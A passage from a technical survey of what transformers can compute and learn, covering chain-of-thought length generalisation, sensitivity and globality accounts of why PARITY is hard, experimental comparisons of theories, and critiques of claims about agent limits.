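The models may have used more tokens than they needed, so Tomlinson and colleagues also turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked it to reason in its answer with a fixed number of words. On triple matching and reachability, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, but 200 words were enough for almost perfect results at size 101. On MAJORITY, GPT-5.2 often refused to count step by step or jumped to a wrong total. One averaging head can compute MAJORITY, so these failures probably come from what the model learned rather than from a limit on expressivity.

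### Chains that work on longer inputs

All these results concern what a transformer can do with some setting of its weights. Length generalisation is a stricter requirement, because a model trained on short inputs and chains must also work on longer ones. Two results about it seem to conflict. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers with a chain of thought can do everything a Turing machine can, in a way that generalises to longer inputs. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) proves that chains which generalise in this way solve only tasks in TC⁰, however long the chains are.

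Both use an idealised learner from *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. The learner is given all correct examples up to some length and selects a simple transformer that fits them. If a C-RASP program can produce the answers, the learner finds a transformer that works at every length once the training examples are long enough. The program may also use simple facts about positions, such as whether a token is the previous one or whether its position is even. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) cites two experimental studies in which the tasks C-RASP can express closely matched those on which real transformers generalise.

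Kraus and colleagues consider a C-RASP program that writes a chain of thought. The program's only information about the input is a fixed number of counts, such as the number of 1s, and the last few input tokens. These determine everything it writes. On an input of N tokens, each count fits into about log N bits, so there are only polynomially many combinations of counts. A TC⁰ circuit can therefore compute the counts and look up the final answer in a table. The table stores only final answers, so this works even if the chain is too long for any computer to run.

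The limit is stricter than TC⁰. AC⁰ circuits can recognise palindromes, but Jiang and colleagues show that no such chain can, because the counts cannot convey the exact contents of half the string.

Jiang and colleagues first prove their positive result for inputs made of one repeated letter. A typical task is deciding whether the number of a's is prime. The count is the only information in such an input, so the chain loses nothing. Each written token names one step of a machine that adds to and subtracts from a few counters, and the model finds a counter's current value by counting the tokens that changed it. The result is consistent with the TC⁰ limit because there is only one input of each length, so a circuit can have the answer for its length built in.

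For ordinary inputs, Jiang and colleagues have to add a special relative position encoding that gives attention access to the binary digits of the current position. The model writes filler tokens until the digits after the first 0 mark where the a's are in the input. For aab, those digits must be 110, which first happens at position 22 (10110 in binary). The model can then treat the word as a number. The two theorems differ on whether the model can use the written tokens to recover the order of the whole input. Common encodings, including the rotary encoding in many language models, do not allow this in the idealised setting.

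The special encoding is only of theoretical interest, because a 20-letter word requires more than two million filler tokens before the computation begins. In experiments on five arithmetic tasks, models trained on lengths up to 100 were at least 99.7% accurate on inputs that repeated a single letter 101 to 300 times. When numbers were written in binary, the models were 100% accurate with the special encoding, but without it their accuracy was at most 0.4% on the longer inputs.

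Kraus and colleagues restore full power differently, by letting the vocabulary grow. They place a distinct marker token, called a signpost, after each input token. A written step can then refer to a cell by its signpost, and a head can find the matching signpost earlier in the text. This approach relies on a learning guarantee for growing vocabularies from *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026).

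The latest write to a cell can't be determined from the signposts alone, and attention heads that count can't reliably find the latest match at every length. Kraus and colleagues therefore have the chain record changes instead of values. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and the chain records 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1. Two changes lead to 1 and one leads away from it, so the cell must now hold 1, regardless of the order of the records. The chain's length stays proportional to the machine's running time plus the input's length.

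They tested these ideas on small transformers trained on lengths up to 30. For PARITY, the chain alternated between "even" and "odd" and had one more token than the input had 1s, so the model never had to find a particular input bit. Models with this format worked at twice the training length, while models with a more standard chain did not. On S₅, signposts extended the range to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes as well improved the results further. Numbered markers also helped three open-weight language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on S₅ and Boolean formulas.

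The TC⁰ limit is weaker for real models than it may seem. Real models are trained with gradient descent, not the idealised learner. The theorem shows only that generalisation fails on some sufficiently long inputs, and does not give that length. A model with a fixed context window also needs only a finite number of signposts. And S₅ lies outside the limit only if even non-uniform TC⁰ circuits cannot solve every problem in NC¹.

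Wei (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, nevertheless applies the limit to language. Sentences such as "either both true and it is not the case that false or false" encode Boolean formulas, so Wei concludes that a pure transformer cannot learn to work out the meaning of nested sentences in general. This conclusion depends on the same assumptions and on unlimited nesting, but Wei notes that nesting in natural language rarely goes deeper than five levels.

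### What long chains cost

A linear chain does not add much to the total computation. For PARITY on a million bits, one pass over the input compares about half a trillion pairs of tokens per head. Writing a million tallies adds another 1.5 trillion, so the total is only four times as large. The waiting time is a bigger problem, because the model must write the tokens one after another. At 100 tokens per second, writing the tallies takes almost three hours. The tallies also double the length of the text, which must fit into the context window and in which attention must find the right tokens.

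Errors also accumulate as chains get longer. If each step is right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of 1,000 steps has no errors only 37% of the time. Tomlinson and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis in which accuracy first rises with chain length, because each step becomes easier, and then falls as errors build up. They also cite a study of maths and science questions in which longer chains went with lower accuracy, though this may be because models write more when questions are harder.

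Training a model to write less can remove unnecessary text, as the results with 200 words suggest. But if a task needs a reasoning chain that grows in proportion to the input, any fixed limit on the chain's length will be too short for long enough inputs. Tools avoid this problem for simple tasks. For example, a model that can run code can count a million bits by writing one short program.

Changing the architecture can also shorten the chain. Steifer's hybrid of recurrent and attention layers needs no chain to return a chosen bit of a string, flipped if the number of 1s is odd. Attention alone, with constant precision and a width proportional to log N, needs a chain whose length grows at least as fast as some power of the input length N. This lower bound applies to soft attention and does not depend on a conjecture. Its proof uses Johan Håstad's theorem that AND/OR circuits of depth d need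 a size exponential in N^(1/(d−1)) to compute PARITY. A circuit can check all possible chains of S tokens at once, but their number is exponential in S, so S must grow at least about as fast as N^(1/(d−1)).

That power can be very small. If the circuit has 30 levels, the bound for a million tokens is the 29th root of a million, or about 1.6 tokens, ignoring constant factors. So the theorem establishes a difference in growth but doesn't imply that inputs of realistic length need a long chain. Models with only recurrent layers do worse on this task. They read the string before they can determine which bit to return and cannot go back to it, so no chain helps, however long, unless their memory can hold almost the whole string.

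## Why training misses solutions that exist

Two layers of soft attention are enough to compute PARITY at every length, but training rarely finds such a solution. Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on eight-bit PARITY, which has only 256 possible inputs. Even with 65,536 training examples, accuracy on the training data was between 49.7% and 59.1% in five runs. The models were large enough to memorise all 256 answers, so the failure came from training, not limited expressivity.

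Other setups can fit PARITY on short strings, but the resulting models fail on longer ones. A theory of learning therefore has to explain both why PARITY is hard to fit and why a good fit does not extend to longer inputs.

### Sensitive functions and sharp minima

Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin, in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace both difficulties to average sensitivity, which is the number of bits in a random input, on average, that would change the answer if flipped on their own. For PARITY on n bits, it is n, because flipping any bit changes the answer.

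For MAJORITY on three bits, no single flip changes the answer for 000 or 111, but each of the other six strings has two bits whose flip changes it. The average sensitivity is therefore 6 × 2 / 8 = 1.5. On longer inputs, MAJORITY is sensitive only on nearly balanced strings, where flipping any one of about half the bits changes the answer. The share of such strings shrinks like 1/√n, so the average sensitivity is about 0.8√n. A function of k fixed bits has an average sensitivity of at most k, because flipping any other bit has no effect.

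One bit moves a transformer's final vector by only a constant divided by n, so a model that computes PARITY has to amplify tiny differences. It can do this with large weights or with layer normalisation. Let B be the amplification by normalisation, multiplied over all layers. Hahn and Rofin proved that

C · (average of B²) ≥ s/√(n log n) − H/n,

where s is the average sensitivity, H is the number of heads and C depends on the size of the weights. For MAJORITY and functions of a few bits, the right-hand side does not grow with n. For PARITY it grows almost like √n, so longer strings require larger weights or more amplification. This describes growth only, because C is enormous. With two layers, a width of 64 and attention matrices of norm 1, it contains a factor of about 10¹¹¹.

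Strong amplification makes a solution fragile. In Chiang and Cholak's PARITY transformer, the vector before the last normalisation has entries t, −t and zeros, and the sign of t gives the answer. For 1,000 tokens, t is about 0.0000015. If a small change in the weights adds a random error of about 0.01 to each entry, the errors are thousands of times larger than t. The normalisation then mostly amplifies the errors, and the model gives nearly every string the same answer. On longer strings t is even smaller, so smaller errors have the same effect.

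Hahn and Rofin showed that every transformer for a highly sensitive function has this weakness. They measure sharpness as the average squared change in the output when all the weights together move a small distance ρ in a random direction. If the model's outputs are +1 and −1 and its width is more than 12 times its number of layers, then as n grows, the sharpness is at least s/n minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the width. For PARITY, s/n is 1, the squared change if every output moved to 0, halfway between the two answers. The bound holds however small ρ is, although a smaller ρ may require longer strings. For MAJORITY, s/n tends to zero, so the theorem does not imply this weakness.

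A solution for PARITY is therefore a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot. Gradient descent lowers the loss by changing the weights in small steps, and it tends to settle in flatter regions. Even if it ends near a solution that works at every length, any remaining error in the weights causes failures on long enough strings.

To test this, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers without a causal mask on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each task and length. They then measured sharpness by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights. Sharpness rose steadily with length for PARITY. It was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose for MAJORITY, returning the first bit and computing the mean. During training on PARITY of 25 bits, sharpness jumped at the same moment that the loss suddenly fell.

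They also trained models on samples of 128 to 512 of the 1,024 strings of ten bits, labelled by random functions. The models' answers on the remaining strings completed each function in a way that made it less sensitive than the original. New models trained on these completed functions had flatter minima than models trained on the originals, as the theory predicts.

A scratchpad, their term for written intermediate steps, removes the difficulty. Each new tally depends only on the previous tally and one input bit, so flipping any other token doesn't change it. In their experiments, sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits. The same reasoning applies to every finite automaton, since each state depends only on the previous state and the current symbol.

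The theory explains the failures on long strings better than those on short ones. The theorem describes the loss around a solution, not the path that training takes, and Hahn and Rofin kept only the runs that had converged. At least 39 of their runs learned PARITY on 25 bits. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that sensitivity also caused their models' failures at eight bits, but at that length the minimum should not yet be very sharp.

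Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, studied how sensitivity is distributed over strings, not only its average. They require the model to clear its threshold by a fixed margin at every length. With this margin and normalisation that has ε = 0, a transformer with random weights almost surely has at least about n^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) strings where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Here D is the width and L is the number of layers. PARITY has no such strings, so the weights that compute it have zero volume in weight space.

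Returning the first bit has no such strings either, because flipping that bit always changes the answer. The theorem therefore excludes this task too, despite its average sensitivity of 1. Kövér and colleagues call such functions provably unlearnable, but trained transformers learn to return the first bit at ordinary lengths. For a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the formula gives about n⁵⁹ strings. This exceeds the number of n-bit strings until n reaches about 530, so the theorem does not apply to shorter inputs. The theorem also concerns random weights, while training moves the weights in a chosen direction.

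Low sharpness can also serve as an assumption about training. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) assumes that a learner fits its training data, and that its weights are no larger and its minimum no sharper than those of a transformer built by hand. The paper's bound on the learner's error for PARITY grows linearly with n if the model writes intermediate steps, and exponentially if it doesn't. Since this is an upper bound, it does not prove that learning without the steps must fail. For a sum of ten parities of two bits each, on 20-bit inputs, a version of the bound that relies partly on measurements becomes informative at 8,192 training examples. The fully proved version needs about two billion examples, although only about a million different inputs exist.

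### When short examples are enough

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, by Xinting Huang and colleagues, assumes a perfect fit on short inputs and examines when it extends to longer ones. For each context length n, an idealised learner considers the transformers that are correct on every input of up to n/2 tokens and picks one whose complexity score is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The score adds up the numbers of layers and heads, the precision, and the size and rank of various weight matrices. It also includes a penalty for attention that depends only on position and links distant tokens. Training on 50-token inputs does not constrain attention between tokens 90 positions apart, and such links could make the model's answers wrong on longer inputs.

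They prove that one Limit Transformer can do the task using positions only in periodic and local ways if and only if the learner keeps its score bounded and, from some length N₀ on, always picks a transformer that is correct on inputs up to its full context length. Roughly, a bounded score leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some length. Once the training inputs are long enough to expose all these mistakes, only correct algorithms remain.

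Writing a C-RASP program is a convenient way to check the condition, because every C-RASP program translates into a suitable Limit Transformer. The guarantee covers plain C-RASP programs when the transformer has no position encoding. If the transformer learns a vector for each position, the guarantee also covers programs that use periodic and local information about positions.

| Task | Positional information needed | Guarantee |
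|---|---|---|
| MAJORITY, Dyck-1, aⁿbⁿcⁿ | none | yes |
| Accept an even number of a's and nothing else | whether the position is even | yes |
| Copy a string without repeated symbols | which token came just before | yes |
| PARITY | not applicable | no C-RASP program exists |
| Decide whether the last symbol other than e is b | not applicable | no C-RASP program exists |
| Copy any string, or add long numbers | not applicable | no suitable Limit Transformer exists |

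Huang and colleagues trained transformers on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 languages that finite automata can recognise, using inputs of up to 50 tokens, and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For 13 of the languages they found a C-RASP program, and for the other four they proved that none exists. The models generalised on the 13 and failed on the four. Circuit classes cannot explain this split, because all the tasks are in TC⁰. Huang and colleagues chose the training settings by looking for good performance at lengths of up to 100, so the test was not entirely blind.

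The results also include a failure that average sensitivity does not predict. The task is to decide whether the last symbol other than e is b. In a random string, only the last few symbols matter, so very few single-symbol changes affect the answer. The models still failed on longer strings, as C-RASP predicts.

### How far this learner is from gradient descent

The idealised learner is given every possible input up to half its context length, which for binary strings of up to 50 bits means about 2 × 10¹⁵ examples. It finds nearly the simplest transformer that fits them all exactly. Gradient descent starts from random weights and reduces the error on a much smaller sample, with no guarantee of a good fit. The theorem therefore does not apply to the eight-bit failures of Altabaa and colleagues, whose models did not fit their training data.

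Ordinary training does not minimise the complexity score either, though in wide models with standard random weights, the score's penalty for distant attention tends to start out small. The theorem also requires the model to use the same algorithm wherever an input begins in the context, and it does not cover the rotary encoding that many language models use.

The theorem also doesn't give a value for N₀. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that, for C-RASP and for transformers with two or more layers, no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length in general. Such an algorithm could be used to decide whether two C-RASP programs always agree, by comparing them on all strings up to that length, but this problem is undecidable. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* reports that a finite-precision fragment of C-RASP has a computable but exponential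 bound. The trained models needed only 50 tokens, so these worst cases are a poor guide to typical tasks. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) instead bounds how many examples a model needs to learn a given C-RASP program, but it includes no experiments.

### The globality barrier

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose a rival account in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, based on how much of the input one must read to get any clue to the answer. A task's globality is the smallest number of tokens that, together with each token's count in the input, carry at least one over a polynomial in n of information about the answer. They conjecture that a standard transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if globality stays constant as n grows.

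Their main example is again telling one ring from two, here with 2n points in total. The model must decide whether two given points are connected. Any n − 1 of the edges look the same in both cases, so globality is at least n. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task for n = 7 (14 points) in 100,000 training steps with 512 new examples each.

Abbe and colleagues proved that gradient descent does not do even slightly better than guessing on a variant with one ring or three. The proof assumes random starting weights, random position encodings, no causal mask, and polynomial limits on the size of the model and on training. Swapping labels in the graph turns the task into many other tasks with almost unrelated answers, and the untrained model is not biased toward any of them. The gradient is nearly the same for all of these tasks, so it carries almost no information about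 which one to learn.

Parities of fixed subsets of the bits are hard to learn for a similar reason. If the answer is the parity of k hidden bits, no group of k − 1 bits gives any information about it, and the learner must find the right k among all n. PARITY of the whole string requires no such search. The number of 1s determines the answer, so Abbe and colleagues expect that some standard transformer can learn it by averaging the input and memorising the answer for each of the n + 1 possible counts. The table compares the two accounts on random n-bit inputs.

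| Task | Average sensitivity | Globality | Which account predicts difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY of all n bits | n | at most 1 | sensitivity |
| Parity of log₂ n fixed bits | log₂ n | log₂ n | globality |
| Parity of n/2 fixed bits | n/2 | n/2 | both |
| Parity of k fixed bits, with k constant | k | k | neither |
| MAJORITY | about 0.8√n | at most 1 | neither |

Evidence on full PARITY is mixed. Hahn and Rofin's successful runs at up to 30 bits fit the prediction that some transformer can learn it, but Altabaa and colleagues' failed runs show that an ordinary setup may not. A transformer that memorises an answer for each number of ones gives no reason to expect success on longer strings, which can contain numbers of ones that never occurred in training. The globality conjecture and C-RASP can therefore both be right, since the conjecture concerns learning at a fixed length and C-RASP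 concerns generalising to longer strings.

Both accounts can overestimate what training learns at realistic input sizes. Altabaa and colleagues found that models rarely learned the parity of a few fixed bits once the input had 64 bits or more, with at most one of 25 runs succeeding at each size. If the number of relevant bits, k, is constant, the search takes polynomial time, but that can still be longer than the available training.

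### Easier examples first

Including easier examples can shorten the search. When Abbe and colleagues mixed rings of all sizes from 2 to 7 into the training data, the model began to learn the size-7 task within 30,000 steps. Starting with small rings and gradually adding larger ones helped it reach high accuracy slightly sooner. The benefit of easier examples fits the globality account, because a few edges are enough to answer the small cases, so the mixture has lower globality. The sensitivity account does not directly explain it, since average sensitivity depends only on the function, not on the training examples.

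*Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) reports that, on small parities, training that gradually lengthened the reasoning or withdrew hints converged with about 200 samples, compared with about a million for direct training. The inputs had only 8 or 16 bits, which allow at most 65,536 different strings, so a lack of information does not explain why direct training did so much worse.

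Starting with fewer examples can also help. In *Sometimes less is more* (2026), transformers learned parities of k bits faster when they spent the first 90% of training on a tenth of the data and then saw the rest, even though the subset was no easier than the full set. Neither account predicts this, since sensitivity concerns all inputs and the proof about rings assumes gradients averaged over the whole distribution.

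### Supervised steps

Writing out intermediate results helps under both accounts, because keeping a running tally also reduces the globality of each step in computing a parity to 2. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers this way to compute the parity of the first half of the input, and the models succeeded even on 400-bit inputs. The same idea works for the rings if the model writes down each point as it follows the edges.

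Extra tokens alone should not be enough for training to find a solution. Abbe and colleagues extended their theorem to scratchpads whose contents receive no supervision, showing that training still fails on the ring task. Blank tokens did help London and Kanade's two-layer models learn full PARITY. This fits the globality account, which classes full PARITY as easy, but is harder to reconcile with the sensitivity account, because blank tokens don't change the sensitivity to the input bits.

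*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trains a model on a curriculum of increasingly difficult parities and lets it produce more intermediate tokens, which are vectors instead of words, as the tasks get harder. The model learned parities that the same curriculum could not teach without the intermediate tokens. A control with neither the curriculum nor the intermediate tokens stayed at 50% accuracy.

A model can sometimes stop writing out intermediate steps once it has learned from them. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), a simplified transformer learned the parity of 9 hidden bits out of 20 with a chain of thought, and training then removed the written tokens one at a time. By the end, its attention selected the hidden bits. Training with the written steps had led the model to the right choice among the 167,960 ways to pick 9 bits from 20. This supports the idea that the search for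 the right bits is the main obstacle for hidden parities. It doesn't test the sensitivity theorem, which permits a solution at 20 bits.

Supervision can also act inside the network. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* describes an additional loss that makes an intermediate layer represent whether a rearrangement of three objects is even or odd. Models trained with this loss consistently learned the method that begins with this parity. Starting with short sequences had a less clear effect. Of five GPT-2 models, three learned the parity method and two learned to merge neighbouring rearrangements. In experiments by Altabaa and colleagues, transformers failed to learn whether a given edge is present in a graph when supervised only on the final answer, but learned it when supervised on every edge.

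### Making the steps work at new lengths

Supervising a model's intermediate steps can make a task learnable without making the solution general. Abbe and colleagues trained a model to follow paths of 6 edges in graphs of 24 points. It was perfect on paths of that length but failed on paths of 12 edges in graphs of the same size.

Their remedy, the inductive scratchpad, changes the attention mask so that each new step can attend only to the question and the previous step. It also renumbers the positions, so the twelfth step gets the same position numbers as the second. The model could then follow the longer paths. For PARITY, they also put random gaps between the input bits so training covered a wider range of positions. Models trained on up to 30 bits then worked on up to 50 or 55, depending on the random start.

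## How the predictions fare on trained transformers and language models

The theories make conflicting predictions about the same tasks. For example, hard attention cannot compute MAJORITY, but a single averaging head can. Altabaa and colleagues worked out what seven theories predict for 19 tasks and compared the predictions with trained models. The tasks include PARITY, MAJORITY, indexed lookup, binary addition, Dyck languages with and without a depth limit, graph reachability, and one to three hops of the kind an induction head performs.

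In the first experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained each four-layer transformer of width 256 on inputs of a single size n, from 8 to 256, and tested it on new inputs of the same size. They graded a task as easy if any of 25 runs at n = 256 covered at least 90% of the distance between guessing and perfect accuracy, which means at least 95% accuracy on a yes-or-no question. In the second, they tested length generalisation by training on sizes 8 to 32 and testing on sizes up to 256. They tried 27 combinations of model size and position encoding, and only one had to work. In the third, they gave five language models written instructions, with reasoning turned off, and tested them on inputs of up to n = 128.

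The table shows how many predictions matched the results. The last row adds a naive rule for comparison.

| Theory | A task is easy if | Same length | Longer inputs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | a program of prefix counts solves it | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| Star-free | it is a star-free language | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | it is in AC⁰ | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
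| Prefix oracle | a fixed number of bits and tokens crosses every cut | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | it is in TC⁰ | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| Massively parallel computation | it takes a fixed number of rounds | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | average sensitivity grows more slowly than n | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Call every task hard | never | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

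C-RASP had the most matches of any theory in all three experiments. But the language models failed on so many tasks that the naive rule scored higher than every theory on the language models. It also scored higher than TC⁰ and massively parallel computation in the first experiment. The scores also depend on the choice of tasks, since Altabaa and colleagues deliberately included many on which the theories disagree.

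### Why "hard" is the safer prediction

In the first experiment, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions came true, but only 47 of the 83 "easy" ones did.

| Theory | "Hard" predictions that came true | "Easy" predictions that came true |
|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 10 of 12 | 6 of 7 |
| Star-free | 9 of 11 | 6 of 8 |
| AC⁰ | 5 of 6 | 7 of 13 |
| Prefix oracle | 5 of 6 | 7 of 13 |
| TC⁰ | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 |
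| Massively parallel computation | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | 1 of 1 | 5 of 8 |

Part of the gap comes from the tasks, because the models failed on 11 of the 19. Calling a randomly chosen task hard would be right 58% of the time, still well below 85%.

Training cannot make a transformer do what an impossibility theorem rules out, but it may also fail to find the weights that a C-RASP program shows to exist. The circuit classes are only upper bounds, so a task within one of them may still have no weights that solve it. Massively parallel computation and the prefix oracle also allow unlimited computation on the information received.

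A "hard" prediction can also be correct for the wrong reason. C-RASP classifies every hop task as hard because its programs cannot match a query with a key. But the small transformers learned single hops, and learned indexed lookup at every size, so they evidently can match queries with keys. They failed at two and three hops, as C-RASP predicted, but something other than an inability to match queries with keys must explain why.

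Some of the failures may also be due to short training, since each run lasted only 2,048 steps. On tasks that required looking up two or three bits and combining them with AND or OR, the models succeeded only up to sizes between 16 and 64, but Altabaa and colleagues expect more data to help.

### Tasks that separate the theories

The small transformers learned MAJORITY, and some trained on inputs of at most 32 bits still solved it on inputs of 256 bits. This contradicts the star-free, AC⁰ and prefix-oracle predictions, which all assume that attention selects tokens and cannot average over them.

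Four theories correctly predicted that the models would fail on PARITY, but the models could not even fit eight-bit strings, which is a failure of training. The models also never learned to return the parity of two bits at positions named in the input, although they could look up a single item. Average sensitivity does not explain this failure, because only two of the data bits matter for any given pair of positions.

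The models succeeded on two hops only at n = 8 and never succeeded on three. The depth was sufficient, since the four-layer transformers of Sanford and colleagues had solved tasks with up to four hops. The difference probably comes from the training, because Sanford and colleagues trained their models on easy and hard cases together, while Altabaa and colleagues trained each model on a single number of hops.

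Dyck-1 without a depth limit appeared hard in the first experiment but easy in the second. The first used only rotary position encodings, and the models succeeded up to 64 pairs of brackets. In the second, one run with a start token and no position encoding worked on up to 256 pairs after training on at most 32. Yang and Chiang's counting program compiles into a transformer with this setup. With a depth limit of four, the models in the first experiment learned the task at every size, but none of the 27 combinations in the second generalised to 256 pairs.

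No position encoding worked on every task. Sinusoidal encodings generalised on lookups within a fixed range of positions, and relative encodings generalised on single hops. Only models without a position encoding generalised on unlimited Dyck-1. None of the seven theories predicts which encoding will suit which task.

### Language models with reasoning off and on

The five language models were GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3.2. None is newer than March 2026. With reasoning off, the only tasks they reliably solved up to n = 128 were checking whether all bits are 1 and checking whether a graph contains a given edge. Both tasks amount to finding one item in a list. The small transformers had failed the edge task when they were supervised only on the final answer.

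On MAJORITY and indexed lookup, the language models had some success with short inputs but failed on longer ones. Small transformers learned both tasks at every size, so the architecture does not explain the larger models' failures. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that the way a model splits text into tokens, its training data, and the need to learn many tasks at once may all contribute. Ordinary text also rarely requires finding an item by its numbered position.

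With reasoning on at medium effort, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to n = 128. The exceptions were the Dyck languages, binary addition, and combining three looked-up bits with AND. The Dyck failures may come from the answer format. With 128 pairs of brackets, the model had to list the legal next symbols at 257 points and get every list right. On binary addition, 3% to 25% of the responses ran out of tokens, depending on the input format.

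Reasoning thus rescued even MAJORITY, so when written steps raise a model's accuracy, it does not follow that the task was impossible without them.

### Do the limits apply to agents?

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, drew a much broader conclusion from a bound on one pass. Whatever the question, attention over N tokens takes about N²·d operations, where d is the length of each vector. They measured a small Llama model and found that it performs about 109 billion operations on any 17-token prompt. They argue that a model must fail on any task that needs more operations than the model performs. According to their theorem, a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is less than N. They also apply this to agents, systems that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps, often with tools.

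One of the paper's examples contradicts its theorem. A prompt for the product of two n × n matrices must contain 2n² numbers, so N² is at least 4n⁴. For two 10 × 10 matrices, attention alone takes at least 40,000·d operations, while the schoolbook method needs only 1,000 multiplications.

A single pass is limited by how many steps it can do in sequence, rather than by the total number of operations. Matrix multiplication needs many operations, but it is in TC⁰ because they can run in parallel. Tracking five objects through a million rearrangements needs only a few million operations, but if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no fixed number of layers can track them through lists of rearrangements of every length.

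For agents, the argument has a simpler flaw. A model that writes T tokens runs T passes, and by Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, about T tokens are enough to simulate T steps of a Turing machine. Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, partly because each pass is as limited as before, but the theorem holds despite that limit. Their other reason is that real token budgets are too small for many tasks. That is a fair practical point, but an agent that can run code does not have to write out a long calculation. They also grant that several models working together can do more than one, which concedes the case for agents, because running one model many times adds serial steps in the same way.

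They also argue that agents cannot check each other's work. Their example is confirming that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, which takes about 10¹⁷ comparisons by trying every route. But the Held–Karp algorithm, published in 1962, needs only about 400 million steps for 20 cities, and an agent could write and run that program. Some tasks, such as listing every string of a given length, do take exponential time, but they take exponential time on every other computer too.

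In 2026, AI systems proved that VP ≠ VNP and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models fail at anything of more than modest complexity. They do not conflict with any theorem about single passes, because just writing down a proof takes thousands of passes.

They also count against a claim by Yuan and colleagues, who cited low benchmark scores as a sign that discrete reasoning is intrinsically difficult for transformers. At the time, the best models scored 23.44% on one set of hard mathematics problems and 29.2% on another. But those models could reason at length before answering, so single-pass limits could not have explained the scores.

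Kruer (2026) gives a better reason for caution in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, a blog post about an AI result on the equations of fluid flow. Kruer argues that pure mathematics is the best case for agents because a theorem's statement is already an exact specification and a program can check the proof. In most other work, somebody has to write the specification first, which can take more effort than doing the work. This is an opinion, but the difference between tasks is real, and it doesn't depend on network depth.

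Extra steps do not make an agent reliable either, even though the additional passes make a correct solution possible. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 tried to solve puzzles by acting in a simulated environment. Their success rates collapsed at a lower level of difficulty than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, and the collapse coincided with the models getting stuck in loops. Both models are now old, so newer ones may behave differently.

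Press coverage of the Sikkas' paper drew a reply from ServiceNow, which sells agents and so has a commercial interest in the matter. According to *ServiceNow boasts of better bots thanks to experience*, ServiceNow executive Amit Zavery said that the paper's conclusions do not apply to the company's products because they rely less on a language model. He did not need that argument, since even a language model on its own escapes a bound on one pass when it runs in a loop.

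### Do the limits matter in practice?

Language models fail on some ordinary questions when they have to answer immediately, so the limits matter even though many of them apply only to extremely long inputs.

In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) tested three open-weight models on 800 questions from each of four benchmarks and on 164 programming problems, with and without written reasoning. Kurtulush limited direct answers to 32 tokens for most questions, 64 for competition mathematics and 256 for programs. Each cell shows the accuracy without written reasoning, then with it.

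| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 23.1% → 91.1% | 13.8% → 73.6% | 39.9% → 93.8% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 16.8% → 84.3% | 4.7% → 63.3% | 31.9% → 87.3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.1% → 78.7% | 68.8% → 71.3% | 82.0% → 84.4% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 90.5% → 90.5% | 82.2% → 85.5% | 94.5% → 95.2% |
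| Programming (HumanEval) | 74.4% → 45.7% | 51.8% → 61.0% | 62.2% → 85.4% |

Written reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points in mathematics and by at most 4.6 points on questions that mostly test knowledge. Accuracy also fell as questions required more sequential steps when models answered without written reasoning, but hardly changed when they used it. The programming results are harder to interpret because a program is itself a long answer that the model writes one token at a time.

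These failures are large, but no theorem predicts them. Kurtulush classes the mathematics benchmarks with the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, but a school word problem in this set takes only two to eight steps, and a 28-layer network could in principle do eight steps of arithmetic in one pass. Models learn arithmetic largely from text that shows the working, so they may never have learned to do it without writing out the steps, which would produce the same pattern of results. How much a problem depends on sequential steps is therefore a useful guide to where a direct answer is risky, though models fail at far fewer steps than the proofs require.

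### When a model needs its written reasoning

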